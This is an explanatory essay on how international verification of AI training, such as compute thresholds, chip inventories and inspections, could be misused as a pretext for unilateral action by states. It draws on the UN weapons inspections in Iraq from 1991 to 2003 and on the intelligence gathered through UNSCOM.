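# Misuse of international AI verification as a pretext for unilateral action

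## What inspecting AI training would involve, and what makes a justification a pretext

International verification of artificial intelligence (AI) means collecting and assessing evidence on whether states keep an agreement about how they develop or use AI. No inspection regime for AI training exists, though researchers have drafted designs for one. In September 2026, a group of governments asked United Nations (UN) members to consider a new body whose tasks would include verifying compliance. As in arms control, verification could help two rivals that both prefer a limit but will not accept it unless each can check on the other.

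Inspections also carry a risk for the states that submit to them, because a government that already wants to punish or attack a rival can cite an inspector's finding as its reason. A pretext is a publicly stated reason that did not drive the decision, or that goes beyond the evidence for it. Unilateral action is a measure that one state or a small group takes without authorisation from the body responsible for the agreement. Nobody has inspected AI training under a treaty, so the evidence on how inspections are used as pretexts has to come from weapons inspections, the monitoring of other treaties and written proposals for AI.

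### Why inspectors would watch the chips

A large AI model is stored as a file of numbers. Developers start with numbers that are close to random and feed the model text, images or other data. After each batch of data, software measures how far the model's predictions were from the right answers and adjusts the numbers slightly to shrink the error. Training repeats this step many times, and each step takes an enormous amount of arithmetic. Developers therefore use specialised chips that carry out many operations in parallel, and link thousands of them inside a data centre to share the work and exchange results. "Compute" is the field's word for this processing power. The size of a training run is the total number of arithmetic operations it takes.

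Inspecting an AI model directly is difficult because nobody can yet read its numbers well enough to show another party reliably what is going on inside it. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's brief *Verification of Frontier AI*, which was written by independent scientists and does not necessarily reflect the UN's position, starts from this difficulty and gives five reasons for monitoring compute instead. Frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models, needs compute, and the amount has roughly doubled every six months over the past decade. Computing clusters take up space and resources, so outsiders can detect them more easily than data or algorithms. Chips can't be copied like files, so a supplier can withhold them. Inspectors can count chips and measure their output. Very few companies produce the most advanced AI chips, and one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes about 90% of them.

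The Board acknowledges that a supplier's ability to withhold chips is awkward because it ties verification to enforcement. Some countries already restrict exports of key hardware. A state that dominates the chip supply could therefore help run the inspections and also have the means to punish.

Proposals of this kind usually include a compute threshold, an agreed number of operations above which a state must declare a training run, accept monitoring of it, or refrain from it. The threshold is an imperfect proxy for danger. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a RAND working paper that has not been formally peer reviewed, points out that even perfect proof that a run stayed below a certain number of operations would not settle whether the rule addresses the risk that motivated it. Conversely, a run slightly above the threshold breaks the rule but may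 produce nothing dangerous. *Verification for International AI Governance*, an Oxford-led report by Harack, Trager and colleagues, adds two reasons why a fixed threshold could become outdated. It makes the deliberately pessimistic assumptions that developers will learn to spread training over many small data centres with little loss of efficiency, and that better algorithms may quickly increase what a given amount of compute can do.

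Experts disagree about how soon any of this could work. Harack and colleagues rate rules on data-centre computation as unverifiable today but verifiable after five years of serious effort. The UN Scientific Advisory Board reports a much wider range of expert opinion on verification built into hardware, from two years and tens of millions of dollars to "total impossibility". Baker and colleagues think that evaders could probably get around the technical methods until much more research is done, but that whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff and national intelligence work could provide some assurance with relatively little preparation. If they are right, a regime set up in a hurry would rely on human sources and spy agencies. They also note that national intelligence is more adversarial and harder for third parties to check. This makes pretexts a greater concern early on, because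 the evidence that is ready first is also the easiest for one state to distort.

### One case, from declaration to report

Suppose a treaty requires states to declare any training run above 10<sup>26</sup> operations. Country A wants to train a large model on 30,000 chips. If each chip performs 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> useful operations a second (all figures here are illustrative), the cluster performs 1.2 × 10<sup>19</sup> a second and crosses the threshold after about 96 days. Country A plans to train the model for 120 days, using roughly 1.2 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations, so it must declare the run.

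The declaration could follow a model that the UN Scientific Advisory Board describes. The developer notifies its own government or a designated international body before training starts, and the company that owns the data centre confirms the notice before letting the developer use the machines.

During the run, the data centre produces attestations, which are tamper-evident records from hardware or software of how chips were used. Baker and colleagues describe three technical sources for this evidence. Security features inside the chips can log what the chips do. Separate devices on the network cables can intercept the data that chips exchange and compare it with the declared work. Sensors can record physical quantities such as power use, which gives an estimate of the total amount of computing. An inspectorate, the body that carries out verification, could also use a sample of the declared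 code and data to repeat part of the computation on its own small, secured cluster. If the results match, the run was probably what Country A declared.

That addresses only whether declared uses of compute obey the rules. Baker and colleagues treat as a separate question whether there are undeclared uses, either on spare capacity at known data centres or at hidden sites. To answer it, the inspectorate needs an inventory, which it makes by adding up the chips that Country A has bought or made and subtracting those that the attestations cover.

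The inventory shows 36,000 chips, but the attestations account for only 30,000. The missing 6,000 may be spares in a warehouse, or broken units that nobody removed from the inventory. A reseller may have shipped them abroad, or they may be running in a building that Country A never declared. Even in the worst case, 6,000 chips on their own would have to run continuously for about sixteen months to reach the threshold.

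The inspectorate asks to visit the warehouse and a second building. If a rival, Country B, had demanded the visit because it suspected a breach, the visit would be a challenge inspection. Country A may have an innocent reason to hesitate, since a visit can show rivals things unrelated to the treaty. The usual compromise is managed access, rules that let the inspected party shield unrelated secrets while still showing that it complies.

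Country A might refuse to cooperate at all. Baker and colleagues note that a treaty could presume that a refusal indicates a substantive violation, as happens in nuclear non-proliferation, and could also define the refusal as a procedural violation. Under the presumption, the refusal would count as evidence of a secret training run, whereas under the procedural rule alone it would show only that Country A had broken its promise to give access.

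Suppose Country A opens the warehouse and part of the second building, and inspectors count 5,200 of the missing chips in storage. The remaining 800 would need about ten years to reach the threshold alone, but nobody can rule out that they belong to a larger hidden stock that never appeared in the inventory. What remains unknown after inspectors have done everything the agreement allows is called residual uncertainty. The inspectorate records it in a report to a political body, where member states decide, under the treaty's voting rules, whether to make a non-compliance finding, which is a formal decision that a party has broken its obligations. The finding does not require proof that a banned AI system exists, so Country A could receive one for careless bookkeeping.

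By now several governments have a document listing 800 advanced chips in Country A as missing. One may sincerely fear a serious threat, while another may have been waiting for an excuse to act against Country A.

### Where diplomacy stands

No government has agreed to anything like the procedure above. The United States and China have a dialogue and a plan for a communication channel. China's commerce ministry said on 24 September 2026 that the two countries had held their first AI dialogue during the eighth round of their economic and trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Xi Jinping was in the United States on a state visit that week, and by the end of it the two governments had agreed on a dialogue about the risks and benefits of AI, with another round in November, and on a channel for communicating about AI-related incidents. Xinhua's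 *Urgent* (2026), a bulletin from China's state news agency, reports only these agreements. The American version uses President Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence". Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, observed that nobody had made clear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would have to tell the other.

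Two months later this was still open. The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, had raised expectations before the leaders' next meeting, in Shenzhen. A summary in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) describes the Shenzhen dialogue as sharing testing methods and creating a direct alert channel. On 17 November, two days before the leaders met, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no announced date for a separate November exchange and no public information on who would staff the channel or what should follow an alert. No account of a separate session seems to have appeared in the days after the summit. EconoTimes also cites Christopher LaRoche, who warned in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that without shared criteria one side could misread a technical event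 as an attack. Such a channel carries claims about incidents but gives neither side a way to check them.

The summit on 19 November produced statements of intent. Trump told reporters the next day that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails" on AI, but KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) found no details of what the guardrails would contain, when negotiations would start or how they would apply. Bessent said that the leaders had also agreed that humans must take part in any major military decision that uses AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* adds that no written statement released after the talks contained the agreement. Xinhua's account, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), has Xi telling Trump that the two countries should work together to "ensure that AI remains under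 human control". The quoted words do not mention military decisions. When an agreement is unwritten and each side describes it differently, compliance is hard to verify and either side can easily accuse the other of breaking it.

On 22 September, leaders and ministers of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing of frontier models before release. They also asked UN members to consider a new international body that would set standards, verify compliance and convene states when AI capabilities cross agreed thresholds. Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, lists the large AI powers that did not sign: the United States, China, the United Kingdom, France, Japan and India. In November, France led a separate, non-binding declaration, which Canada, Japan, Norway, the Netherlands and Bahrain joined along with companies such as Anthropic,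 OpenAI and Microsoft. It promises more information sharing and early warning of "serious cyber and AI control incidents". Florian Martin-Bariteau, who directs the University of Ottawa's Centre for Law, Technology and Society, told Global News that "it will never work" without regulators to follow up.

Of these texts, only the September call raises the idea of an international body to verify compliance, and the two states whose training runs would matter most did not join it. VOA reports that Trump has since said the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI.

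### What a state can do alone

States already act alone on AI without relying on inspectors. On 16 November, three days before Trump met Xi, the US Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips in overseas data centres where Chinese entities rent computing power, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Such export controls are the mildest measure on the list because they slow a rival's next cluster without shutting down its existing ones.

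Sanctions have wider effects because they can cut a company off from suppliers, banks and customers. One example is the US trade blacklist. Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* describes Bessent faulting the Commerce Department for not adding Megaspeed International to the list. The company has ties to a businesswoman under investigation for possible chip smuggling. Under a verification regime, a report of missing chips could be grounds for a similar listing.

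If the devices that monitor chips can also slow them or shut them down, whoever controls the devices could stop another country's training run remotely, which has no close parallel in older inspections. Baker and colleagues recognize this danger and suggest requiring several parties to approve any such enforcement action. A state that bypassed the joint approval would be using the treaty's equipment to act unilaterally.

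Cyber sabotage needs no such equipment. An intruder could corrupt training data, delete a model's weights or interfere with a data centre's cooling, and the victim might take weeks to tell sabotage from a fault. A strike on a data centre with missiles or explosives is the most violent option. It would destroy chips that take a long time to replace, could kill the people who work there, and would cut off any hospitals, banks or other customers that rely on the same data centre. The UN Scientific Advisory Board treats protecting frontier models from sophisticated physical and cyber attacks as a central problem.

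Finally, a state can abandon its own limits. It announces that the other side has cheated and that it no longer considers itself bound, then trains whatever AI systems it wants. This involves no military attack and has few downsides for the state. Honest and dishonest reasons also look more alike here than for the other actions, because a state that keeps to a limit while its rival ignores it may really fall behind.

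"Unilateral" describes who decided on these measures and does not imply that they are illegal or wrong. Governments set export controls every year on their own authority, and a state under attack does not have to wait for international approval to defend itself. Determining whether the stated reason for a measure was the real one requires different evidence from determining who decided on it.

### Four signs of a pretext

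Motives are hard to prove, but a false or inflated justification tends to leave traces in the record. Four of them are worth looking for in any case where a government has pointed to inspections to justify acting alone:

1. The decision preceded the finding.
2. The public claim went beyond the finding.
3. The state bypassed an agreed procedure that was available to it.
4. The action's aims went beyond remedying the breach.

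Timing is the most telling of these and usually the last to become public. If Country B's cabinet approved a strike in March and the inspectorate reported the missing chips in June, the report cannot have caused the decision. An earlier plan would not be enough to show this, because defence ministries draw up plans against many rivals that they never attack. Telling a plan from a decision can require minutes, orders or memoirs that appear years later.

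Observers can spot a gap between a government's claim and the inspectors' finding much sooner, because both texts may be public. The inspectorate wrote that 800 chips were unaccounted for. If Country B's president tells the nation that Country A is training a forbidden model at a secret site, the president has added a model, a site and an intention to that finding. This could still be an honest mistake, because officials may mistakenly believe the larger claim based on intelligence they cannot publish. The gap is stronger evidence of a pretext if the officials' private assessments were more cautious than the speech.

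If Country B had the right to demand a challenge inspection of the second building but sent aircraft instead, it passed up the step most likely to settle the question. But a formal right to inspect may not be usable in practice. Country A might be able to veto the inspection, or the inspection might take six months when the suspected training run would finish in two. A government in that position can have a sincere reason to go around the rules. The useful test is whether it tried the procedure, or at least explained at the time why the procedure could not work.

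A country's choice of targets and its terms for stopping show its aims. A remedy for 800 missing chips would be to find them, count them and put them under monitoring. If Country B demands that Country A close its entire AI industry or that Country A's government resign, or keeps sanctions in place after inspectors have located the chips, then the missing chips were not its whole reason for acting. Some excess in demands is normal, though, because states often ask for more than they expect to get, and a country that has caught another cheating may reasonably want stronger guarantees than before.

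No single sign proves a pretext, because a government can rush past a procedure out of fear, and a president can exaggerate a threat he believes in. An innocent explanation is less plausible when several signs occur together, particularly if the decision to act came before the justification.

None of the four depends on whether Country A was innocent. Whether a breach occurred is a separate question from whether it motivated the accuser. If Country B sincerely but wrongly believed there was a breach, its action rested on a mistake. If there was a breach and Country B acted to end it, its action was enforcement, lawful or not. But a real violation can still serve as a pretext. Suppose inspectors do find the 800 chips in a hidden hall, training a model that the treaty forbids. If Country B's ministers had decided on the strike a year earlier to cripple a commercial competitor, they would be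 right about the chips, but their public reason for the strike would still be false.

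## How a finding of breach becomes a claimed right to use force: Iraq, 1991 to 2003

Iraq obstructed United Nations weapons inspectors, and the United States and Britain cited this obstruction when they bombed Iraq in December 1998 and again when they led an invasion in March 2003. The UN Security Council, which can authorise force under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, passed no new resolution authorising either attack. The two governments said they did not need one because Iraq's breach of its disarmament terms had revived the Council's 1990 authorisation to use force. Lawyers call this the revival argument.

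### From Kuwait to disarmament

The UN Security Council authorised force against Iraq in *Resolution 678 (1990)*. It adopted the resolution on 29 November 1990, almost four months after Iraq invaded Kuwait, by twelve votes to two with China abstaining. If Iraq did not comply with the Council's demands by 15 January 1991, states cooperating with Kuwait could use "all necessary means", the Council's usual phrase for force. They could use it to uphold resolution 660, which had demanded that Iraq withdraw, "and all subsequent relevant resolutions", and to restore peace and security in the area.

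A US-led coalition drove Iraq out of Kuwait in early 1991. On 3 April the UN Security Council set the terms of peace in *Resolution 687 (1991)*. Iraq had to accept the destruction, under international supervision, of its chemical and biological weapons and of missiles with a range above 150 kilometres. It also had to give up any material usable in nuclear weapons. A new inspectorate, the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM), would check this with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). A formal ceasefire began once Iraq notified the UN that it accepted the terms. The resolution did not settle what would happen to the ceasefire if Iraq later broke them.

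The revival argument fills that gap. Goldsmith (2003), then Attorney General and the British government's chief legal adviser, set it out in nine short steps in a written answer to the House of Lords. Its central claim is that resolution 687 suspended but did not end the authority to use force under resolution 678, so a "material breach" of resolution 687 revives that authority. The term comes from treaty law, where it means a violation serious enough to let the other side suspend or end the agreement.

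American government lawyers made a more direct argument. The Office of Legal Counsel, the part of the US Justice Department that advises the executive branch, counted resolution 687 among the "subsequent relevant resolutions" that resolution 678 allowed states to use force to uphold. But "subsequent" may refer only to the resolutions that the Council had passed between 660 and 678, because 678 opens by listing them. All of those dealt with Kuwait.

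### Who may declare a breach

This argument leaves open who decides that a breach is material, and Britain and the United States disagreed on that. In secret advice to Prime Minister Tony Blair on 7 March 2003, ten days before the public answer, Goldsmith as Attorney-General (2003) explained that Britain had always left the decision to the Council, because the Council had set the ceasefire conditions. The United States held that a breach was an objective fact that any member state could assess for itself. Goldsmith knew of no other state that shared the American view.

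Under the British view, a government that wanted to attack still had to persuade other Security Council members that Iraq had committed a serious violation, while the American view allowed that government to conclude from an inspectors' report or its own intelligence that it could resume the war.

The American position has some merit. The ceasefire was between Iraq on one side and Kuwait and its coalition partners on the other, so the United States was a party to it, and under an ordinary treaty each party judges for itself whether another has broken the terms. But the Council wrote this ceasefire, and in the last paragraph of resolution 687 it gave itself the task of taking "such further steps as may be required". It also kept the power to decide when Iraq had disarmed enough for other countries to resume buying its exports. It would be odd for the Council to keep that decision for itself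 but let individual governments decide on war.

The first use of the revival argument fitted the British version. On 8 and 11 January 1993 the Council's president issued statements condemning particular Iraqi failures, and coalition aircraft attacked between 13 and 18 January. The Attorney-General also cites a 1992 opinion in which the UN's Legal Counsel accepted that the authority to use force could revive, but left it to the Council to determine when a breach had occurred.

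### December 1998

Throughout 1998 the United States threatened force to get inspectors into Iraqi sites. *Bypassing the Security Council* (Lobel and Ratner, 1999) recounts that early that year American officials said Iraq would face a "significant" military campaign unless it gave unconditional access, and insisted that existing resolutions gave them the authority to carry it out. Iraq stopped cooperating with UNSCOM in the autumn. In November the Security Council condemned this in resolution 1205, and the United States prepared to bomb. It called off the attack at the last minute when Iraq agreed to let inspections resume.

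Richard Butler, the Australian diplomat who ran UNSCOM, then had to report on whether Iraq was keeping its promise, and on 15 December he reported that it had not cooperated fully. The inspectors left the country, and on 16 December the United States and Britain began Operation Desert Fox, a four-day bombing campaign. According to a legal paper hosted by Night's Lantern, an advocacy site, Washington asked for the withdrawal and Butler agreed without consulting the Council. Whoever asked for it, the withdrawal had a good reason, because the bombs would have endangered staff who stayed. It also ended inspections in Iraq for almost four years, because Iraq refused to let the inspectors back.

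Britain relied on resolution 1205 as the Council's finding of breach. But that resolution predated Iraq's promise to resume cooperation, and the complaint in December was that Iraq had broken the promise. The Council, which had had Butler's report for about a day, had made no finding about the broken promise. So Britain's own rule, that the Council must judge the breach, was at best half satisfied.

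The evidence on the four signs of a pretext is mixed for 1998. American plans to strike predated Butler's report, but President Clinton had cancelled an attack a month earlier when Iraq backed down, which suggests that obstruction did affect the decision. Critics pointed out that the House of Representatives was about to impeach Clinton, and it did so on the last day of the bombing. The timing justifies suspicion, but it doesn't show what his motive was.

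The public claims went only somewhat beyond the finding. Butler had reported on Iraq's cooperation and had not identified working weapons factories. Washington said it wanted to degrade Iraq's ability to make and use weapons of mass destruction, which assumed Iraq had that ability. Brian Jones, formerly the British defence ministry's senior analyst on such weapons, told the BBC in 2004 that his colleagues had little confidence that any of the bombed sites were actively producing these weapons.

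Only 11 of Desert Fox's 97 targets were weapons production or storage sites. Another 32 were anti-aircraft missile batteries, which any air force would attack to protect its pilots. The palaces and the barracks of the Republican Guard, the government's elite troops, are harder to explain as disarmament. William Arkin, a former US Army intelligence analyst, argued at the time that the real purpose was to destabilise the government, and Congress had voted money for Iraqi opposition groups in October. But the bombing stopped after four days with Saddam Hussein still in power. The clearest sign of misuse is that the two governments bypassed the Council. Desert Fox looks more like enforcement without authority, by governments that also wanted to weaken the regime, than like an attack that merely used the inspections as cover.

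### Resolution 1441 and "automaticity"

By October 2002 the United States wanted a resolution that would support an invasion. American officials told reporters that their draft would give them authority to act, and also that they could use force without the Council's authority (RFE/RL, 2002). Russia's ambassador, Sergey Lavrov, objected to "the automaticity of the use of force" in the draft, according to UN News' *Security Council holds closed-door consultations on Iraq, agrees to meet again Friday* (2002). Diplomats used "automaticity" to mean that a breach would lead to force without a new Council decision.

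All fifteen members voted for the compromise, resolution 1441, on 8 November. The text, printed in the United Nations' *Security Council Holds Iraq in 'Material Breach' of Disarmament Obligations* (2002), works in stages:

- Paragraph 1 contains a finding that Iraq "has been and remains in material breach" of resolution 687.
- Paragraph 2 holds back the consequences by giving Iraq "a final opportunity to comply", under stricter inspections.
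- Paragraph 3 requires a complete declaration of Iraq's weapons programmes within 30 days.
- Paragraph 4 makes false statements or omissions in that declaration, and any failure to cooperate fully, a "further material breach", to go to the Council "for assessment".
- Paragraph 11 tells the heads of the IAEA and of UNMOVIC, the commission that had replaced UNSCOM, to report any interference or non-compliance immediately.
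- Paragraph 12 commits the Council to meet at once on such a report "in order to consider the situation".
- Paragraph 13 recalls that Iraq had received repeated warnings of "serious consequences".

The later dispute centered on the word "consider" in paragraph 12. The Council promised to consider the matter but not to decide it, and it did not settle what states could do if it considered the matter without reaching agreement.

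The record of the UN Security Council's *4644th meeting* (2002) shows members using the word "automaticity" for different things as they explained their votes that morning. John Negroponte, the American ambassador, said that the resolution contained no "hidden triggers" and no "automaticity", and that any further breach would return to the Council for discussion. He then added that if the Council failed to act decisively, the resolution "does not constrain any Member State" from defending itself or enforcing UN resolutions. The British ambassador also denied automaticity, then promised that Britain would see Iraq's disarmament completed. France's ambassador welcomed the disappearance of "all ambiguity" and understood that the Council would keep control at every stage. Mexico's ambassador understood the text to rule out force without the Council's explicit agreement.

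The Americans and the British thus took "no automaticity" to guarantee only a Security Council meeting. They also disagreed with China and Russia over who could start the process by reporting a violation. Negroponte mentioned reports by UNMOVIC, the IAEA "or a Member State", while China and Russia, according to the United Nations summary, stressed that only the two inspectorates had that authority.

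### How the British advice changed

The British legal record is unusually full because of the Iraq Inquiry, the official investigation led by John Chilcot, which reported in 2016. According to the Inquiry's *Advice on the Legal Basis for Military Action*, Goldsmith was pessimistic at first. When the Foreign Secretary, Jack Straw, told him in November 2002 that the Council had basically ordered Iraq to "comply or else", Goldsmith answered that the question was who would decide the "or else". He initially thought only the Council could.

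Goldsmith changed his mind in stages. In January and February he discussed the negotiations with Britain's ambassador to the UN and with American lawyers in Washington. They pointed out that the final text left out wording proposed by France and Russia that would have required a second decision. He found the Americans sincere, but told Blair that he had "very little hard evidence" of what France had understood, beyond a couple of telegrams.

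On 7 March he advised that a "reasonable case" existed for acting without another resolution, but that a new resolution was the safest course and a court might well reject that case. He added that the case would hold only with "hard evidence of non-compliance and non-cooperation", and that the views of UNMOVIC and the IAEA on this point would be "highly significant".

Admiral Boyce, for the armed forces, and the government's senior solicitor, for the civil service, asked Goldsmith for a firmer answer on whether an invasion would be lawful. On 13 March he concluded that the "better view" was that it would be lawful.

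That conclusion still depended on Iraq having committed a further material breach. On 14 March Goldsmith's office asked Blair's office to confirm that Blair believed it had, describing the question as "a judgment for the Prime Minister". Blair's office replied the next day that this was his "unequivocal view". The Iraq Inquiry found it unclear what grounds Blair had relied on. He had neither asked for nor received considered advice on the evidence, and the letters did not mention the inspectors' views.

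British governments had maintained for more than a decade that the Council must find the breach, but now one head of government, Blair, did so in practice. A defender of the advice could reply that the Council had already made the finding in paragraph 4, by defining any failure to cooperate fully as a material breach, and that Blair only had to notice that Iraq had failed. But that required a judgement about facts, and the Council had asked for reports so that it could assess those facts. In the seventh step of his public answer of 17 March, Goldsmith wrote, "It is plain that Iraq has failed so to comply", without identifying who had determined this.

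The Iraq Inquiry rejected a suggestion that the letters were a secret bargain and found that nobody misled the Cabinet. But it concluded that ministers should have known how uncertain the legal position was before they confirmed that diplomacy had ended.

### Was the revival argument any good?

Goldsmith conceded that few academic lawyers accepted the revival argument, but it has a respectable basis in the texts. In resolution 687 the Council expressly affirmed its earlier resolutions, including 678, except where it changed them, and no later resolution cancelled the authority to use force. Resolution 1441 recalled that authority in its preamble and then declared Iraq in material breach. The chapter *International Law and the 2003 Campaign against Iraq* goes further, arguing that the 1991 Gulf War had never legally ended. There is also a practical argument that if a defeated aggressor can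 obtain a ceasefire by promising to disarm, break the promise, and then rely on one friendly veto in the Council, later promises of this kind will be worth little.

Iraq's record also gave the Council very little reason to trust it. In November 2002 the British ambassador reminded the Council that inspectors had stood by while documents burned and convoys left by the back door. In early 2003 inspectors found missiles that exceeded the UN's limits. Head of Legal, a lawyer's blog that defends the advice, counts this as a further breach. Straw told Parliament that nobody in the Council claimed Iraq had fully complied.

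A group of British lawyers argued against revival in MEED's *Prominent UK lawyers dispute legality of war on Iraq*. They said the Council had authorised force in 1990 to liberate Kuwait, and had given that authority to states "co-operating with the government of Kuwait". Twelve years later, Kuwait was free and the coalition had dispersed. Resolution 687 made the ceasefire conditional on Iraq accepting its terms, which Iraq had done, and did not provide that the ceasefire would lapse if Iraq later failed to comply with them.

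The negotiating history of resolution 1441 is weaker support for the invasion than the Americans suggested. France and Russia failed to get an explicit requirement for a second decision, but Goldsmith, the Attorney-General, also recorded that the United States had first asked the Council to authorise "all necessary means" in advance and had failed to get that. The rejected drafts show that neither side could get its position written into the resolution. Goldsmith saw that, on the American reading, the attack could go ahead even if an overwhelming majority of the Council opposed force at the promised meeting.

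The case against revival is strongest on what the subtitle of Lobel and Ratner's article calls "ambiguous authorizations to use force". If an unclear resolution counts as permission, a state that wants to fight only has to block any wording that would clarify it, instead of winning the votes for authorisation. Since the Charter generally forbids force and treats authorisation as the exception, it makes more sense to put the burden on the state that wants to attack. The Inquiry took no position on whether the invasion was legal, and Scottish Legal News' *Iraq Inquiry* reports Chilcot's view that only a properly constituted, internationally recognised court could resolve the question.

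### The four signs in 2003

The timing suggests a pretext more strongly in 2003 than in 1998, at least for the United States. The Iraq Inquiry concluded that the United States turned towards regime change after the attacks of September 2001 and the fall of the Taliban, about a year before inspectors returned to Iraq. This did not mean it had already decided to invade, but the aim did not come from UNMOVIC's findings, because UNMOVIC had not yet started work in the country.

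Many officials seem to have sincerely believed that Iraq had banned weapons. They were wrong. The US-led survey after the war concluded in 2004 that Iraq's capability had essentially gone in 1991, and some of the evidence, such as the documents about uranium from Niger, was forged. Chilcot, quoted in Solicitors Journal, blamed flawed intelligence that nobody had challenged. The public claims about the Council are harder to explain as a mistake. On 17 March Straw told Parliament that France, by threatening a veto, had ensured that the Council could not act. Five days earlier he and Blair had privately concluded that they had no chance of a majority, so the resolution would have failed even without a veto.

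The record on procedure is divided. Britain sought a second resolution, which a government using the inspections purely as cover might not have done. Britain and the United States then abandoned the resolution and cut short inspections that had lasted less than four months. France, Germany and Russia had proposed giving the inspectors more time. Straw replied that Saddam Hussein would have used the time to string them along, a reasonable fear given the previous decade. Chilcot nevertheless concluded that Britain joined the invasion "before the peaceful options for disarmament had been exhausted".

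The invasion's aims went well beyond remedying the breach. It removed the whole government, although Goldsmith had warned that "regime change cannot be the objective of military action". He allowed that removing Saddam Hussein might be lawful if it was a necessary and proportionate way to disarm Iraq. The United States was interested in regime change before the inspections, so Iraq's breaches look like a justification for its existing policy. For Britain, a mistaken belief that Iraq had the weapons and a wish to support the United States are at least as plausible an explanation. Whatever either country's motive, Iraq had in fact failed to cooperate.

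### What an AI agreement would have to state

An AI agreement could easily repeat the wording of resolution 1441. If it required a complete declaration of chips and, like paragraph 4 of the resolution, treated any omission as a material breach, Country A's 800 missing chips would put the country in breach, whatever the cause. The international body proposed in September 2026 would convene states, which is all that paragraph 12 guaranteed.

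Three clauses would close the gaps that the United States and Britain used:

1. Only the agreement's political body, after considering a report from the inspectorate, may determine that a party is in breach. A party's own assessment is not a determination.
2. A determination of breach authorises no measure by itself, and neither does a failure to agree on one. Any authorisation requires a separate decision that states its purpose, who may act and when it expires.
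3. No authorisation from before the agreement, and none that has expired or been suspended, revives because of a later breach.

Under the first clause, Blair's letter would have had no legal effect, and the United States could not have argued that a breach was a matter of objective fact. The second clause covers what paragraph 12 left open, including what happens if the meeting deadlocks. The third prevents states from relying on a 1990 authorization to use force in 2003.

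Such wording may restrain some states and not others, but it would probably have restrained Britain. The head of its armed forces wanted a clear legal answer before the invasion, and according to openDemocracy's *Was Britain's military action in Iraq legal*, Blair would most likely have had to pull out if Goldsmith had advised that the Council had not authorised the invasion. Losing an ally can make an attack harder to carry out, though the United States could have invaded Iraq without British troops.

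Although the United States said openly that it could act without the Council, its negotiators refused any text that made force depend on a second Council decision. They would hardly have bothered if the wording made no difference to them. This is modest evidence that clear wording can hamper even a very powerful state, and a reason to expect such a state to resist it. Byers, a legal scholar, defends the deliberate ambiguity of resolution 1441 as a pragmatic way to preserve the rules on force for a better time, when the alternative was an open break. Negotiators of an AI agreement might face the same choice if the United States or China refused to sign anything clearer.

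The clauses would stop a government from claiming the agreement's authority, but it could still claim self-defence, as Negroponte had reserved the right to do. Goldsmith accepted self-defence only against an actual or imminent attack and rejected a wider right to pre-empt future dangers. Under that test, a government that feared a rival's next AI model would have to argue that a training run was an imminent attack, which is much harder to establish than an omission from a declaration. It could impose export controls or leave the agreement without making that argument.

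Clear wording also has a drawback for honest states. If Country A really were training a forbidden model and had enough allies to block a determination, Country B would have to either break the agreement or wait while the training run finished.

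## How inspections can supply intelligence and targets

Inspections can help a government to act alone even if the inspectors never report a breach. To check whether a country is keeping an agreement, inspectors learn which of its buildings matter, what happens inside them and who guards them. An attacker needs much the same knowledge, which makes an attack easier and more likely to succeed, though it does nothing to justify one. The fullest record of this problem comes from UNSCOM's work in Iraq.

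### Borrowed staff and borrowed equipment

UNSCOM's leaders first thought they might disarm Iraq in as little as a year, and the Security Council did not want to create a permanent bureaucracy. Governments therefore lent UNSCOM much of its staff, as Rolf Ekéus, the Swedish diplomat who ran it until 1997, explained in Arms Control Today's *Shifting Priorities* (2000). These staff signed contracts that gave them the same duties as other UN field staff. But their own governments generally kept paying them, according to the United Nations' organisational plan (2000) for UNMOVIC, UNSCOM's successor.

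UNSCOM also borrowed equipment, including a U-2 spy plane that the United States lent it from August 1991. Inspectors later took some of the plane's photographs to Israel for analysis. UNSCOM became more dependent on such help after 1995, when inspectors realised how elaborate Iraq's system for hiding its weapons programmes was (Weiner, 1999, *The Case of the Spies Without a Country*). They wanted to listen to the people doing the hiding. The United States was one of the few governments that could supply the technology, but it would not share the results widely. By March 1998 UNSCOM was using an American eavesdropping system so secret that only a handful of Americans, Britons, Australians and New Zealanders had full access to it.

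The secrecy had a practical reason. Gordon Oehler, who had directed the CIA's Nonproliferation Center, told Weiner that letting in the French, Chinese and Russians would have killed the operation. Inspectors who wanted to surprise Iraq could not brief every member of the Security Council beforehand. Because of the secrecy, most of the governments in whose name UNSCOM worked could not check what the equipment was collecting, or for whom.

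In 1991 American team leaders reported their findings directly to Washington, and Ekéus says he stopped the practice. In September 1996 he complained to the director of the CIA that UNSCOM had carried out three "special collection missions" that year and had received none of the data.

### Two eavesdropping operations

In January 1999, three weeks after the Desert Fox bombing, Gellman (1999) reported in *The Washington Post* that UN Secretary-General Kofi Annan had what he considered convincing evidence that UNSCOM had helped the United States eavesdrop on Saddam Hussein's security apparatus. Gellman cited unnamed confidants of Annan. Annan rejected what these "so-called confidants" had claimed about his state of mind the same day, according to the United Nations' *Secretary-General Replies to 'Washington Post' Story on UNSCOM* (1999).

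The American government confirmed that it had collected intelligence on Iraq through UNSCOM, the UN weapons inspection commission. *U.S. Says It Collected Iraq Intelligence Via UNSCOM* (Lippman and Gellman, 1999) reported that the United States had monitored the coded radio messages of Saddam Hussein's inner circle, on and off, for nearly three years. In the operation, code-named Shake the Tree, UNSCOM timed inspections so that the Americans could watch and listen while Iraqis moved forbidden material out of the way.

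Arms Control Today's *UN Creates New Panel to Review Iraqi Disarmament* gives the official defence. UNSCOM had asked for the interception, and UN resolutions called on states to help it with information. Washington gave the intercepted material relevant to disarmament to Richard Butler, Ekéus's successor, and Butler's American deputy, Charles Duelfer, and kept the rest. Officials blamed Iraq for the overlap, because the organisations that hid its weapons also protected its leader.

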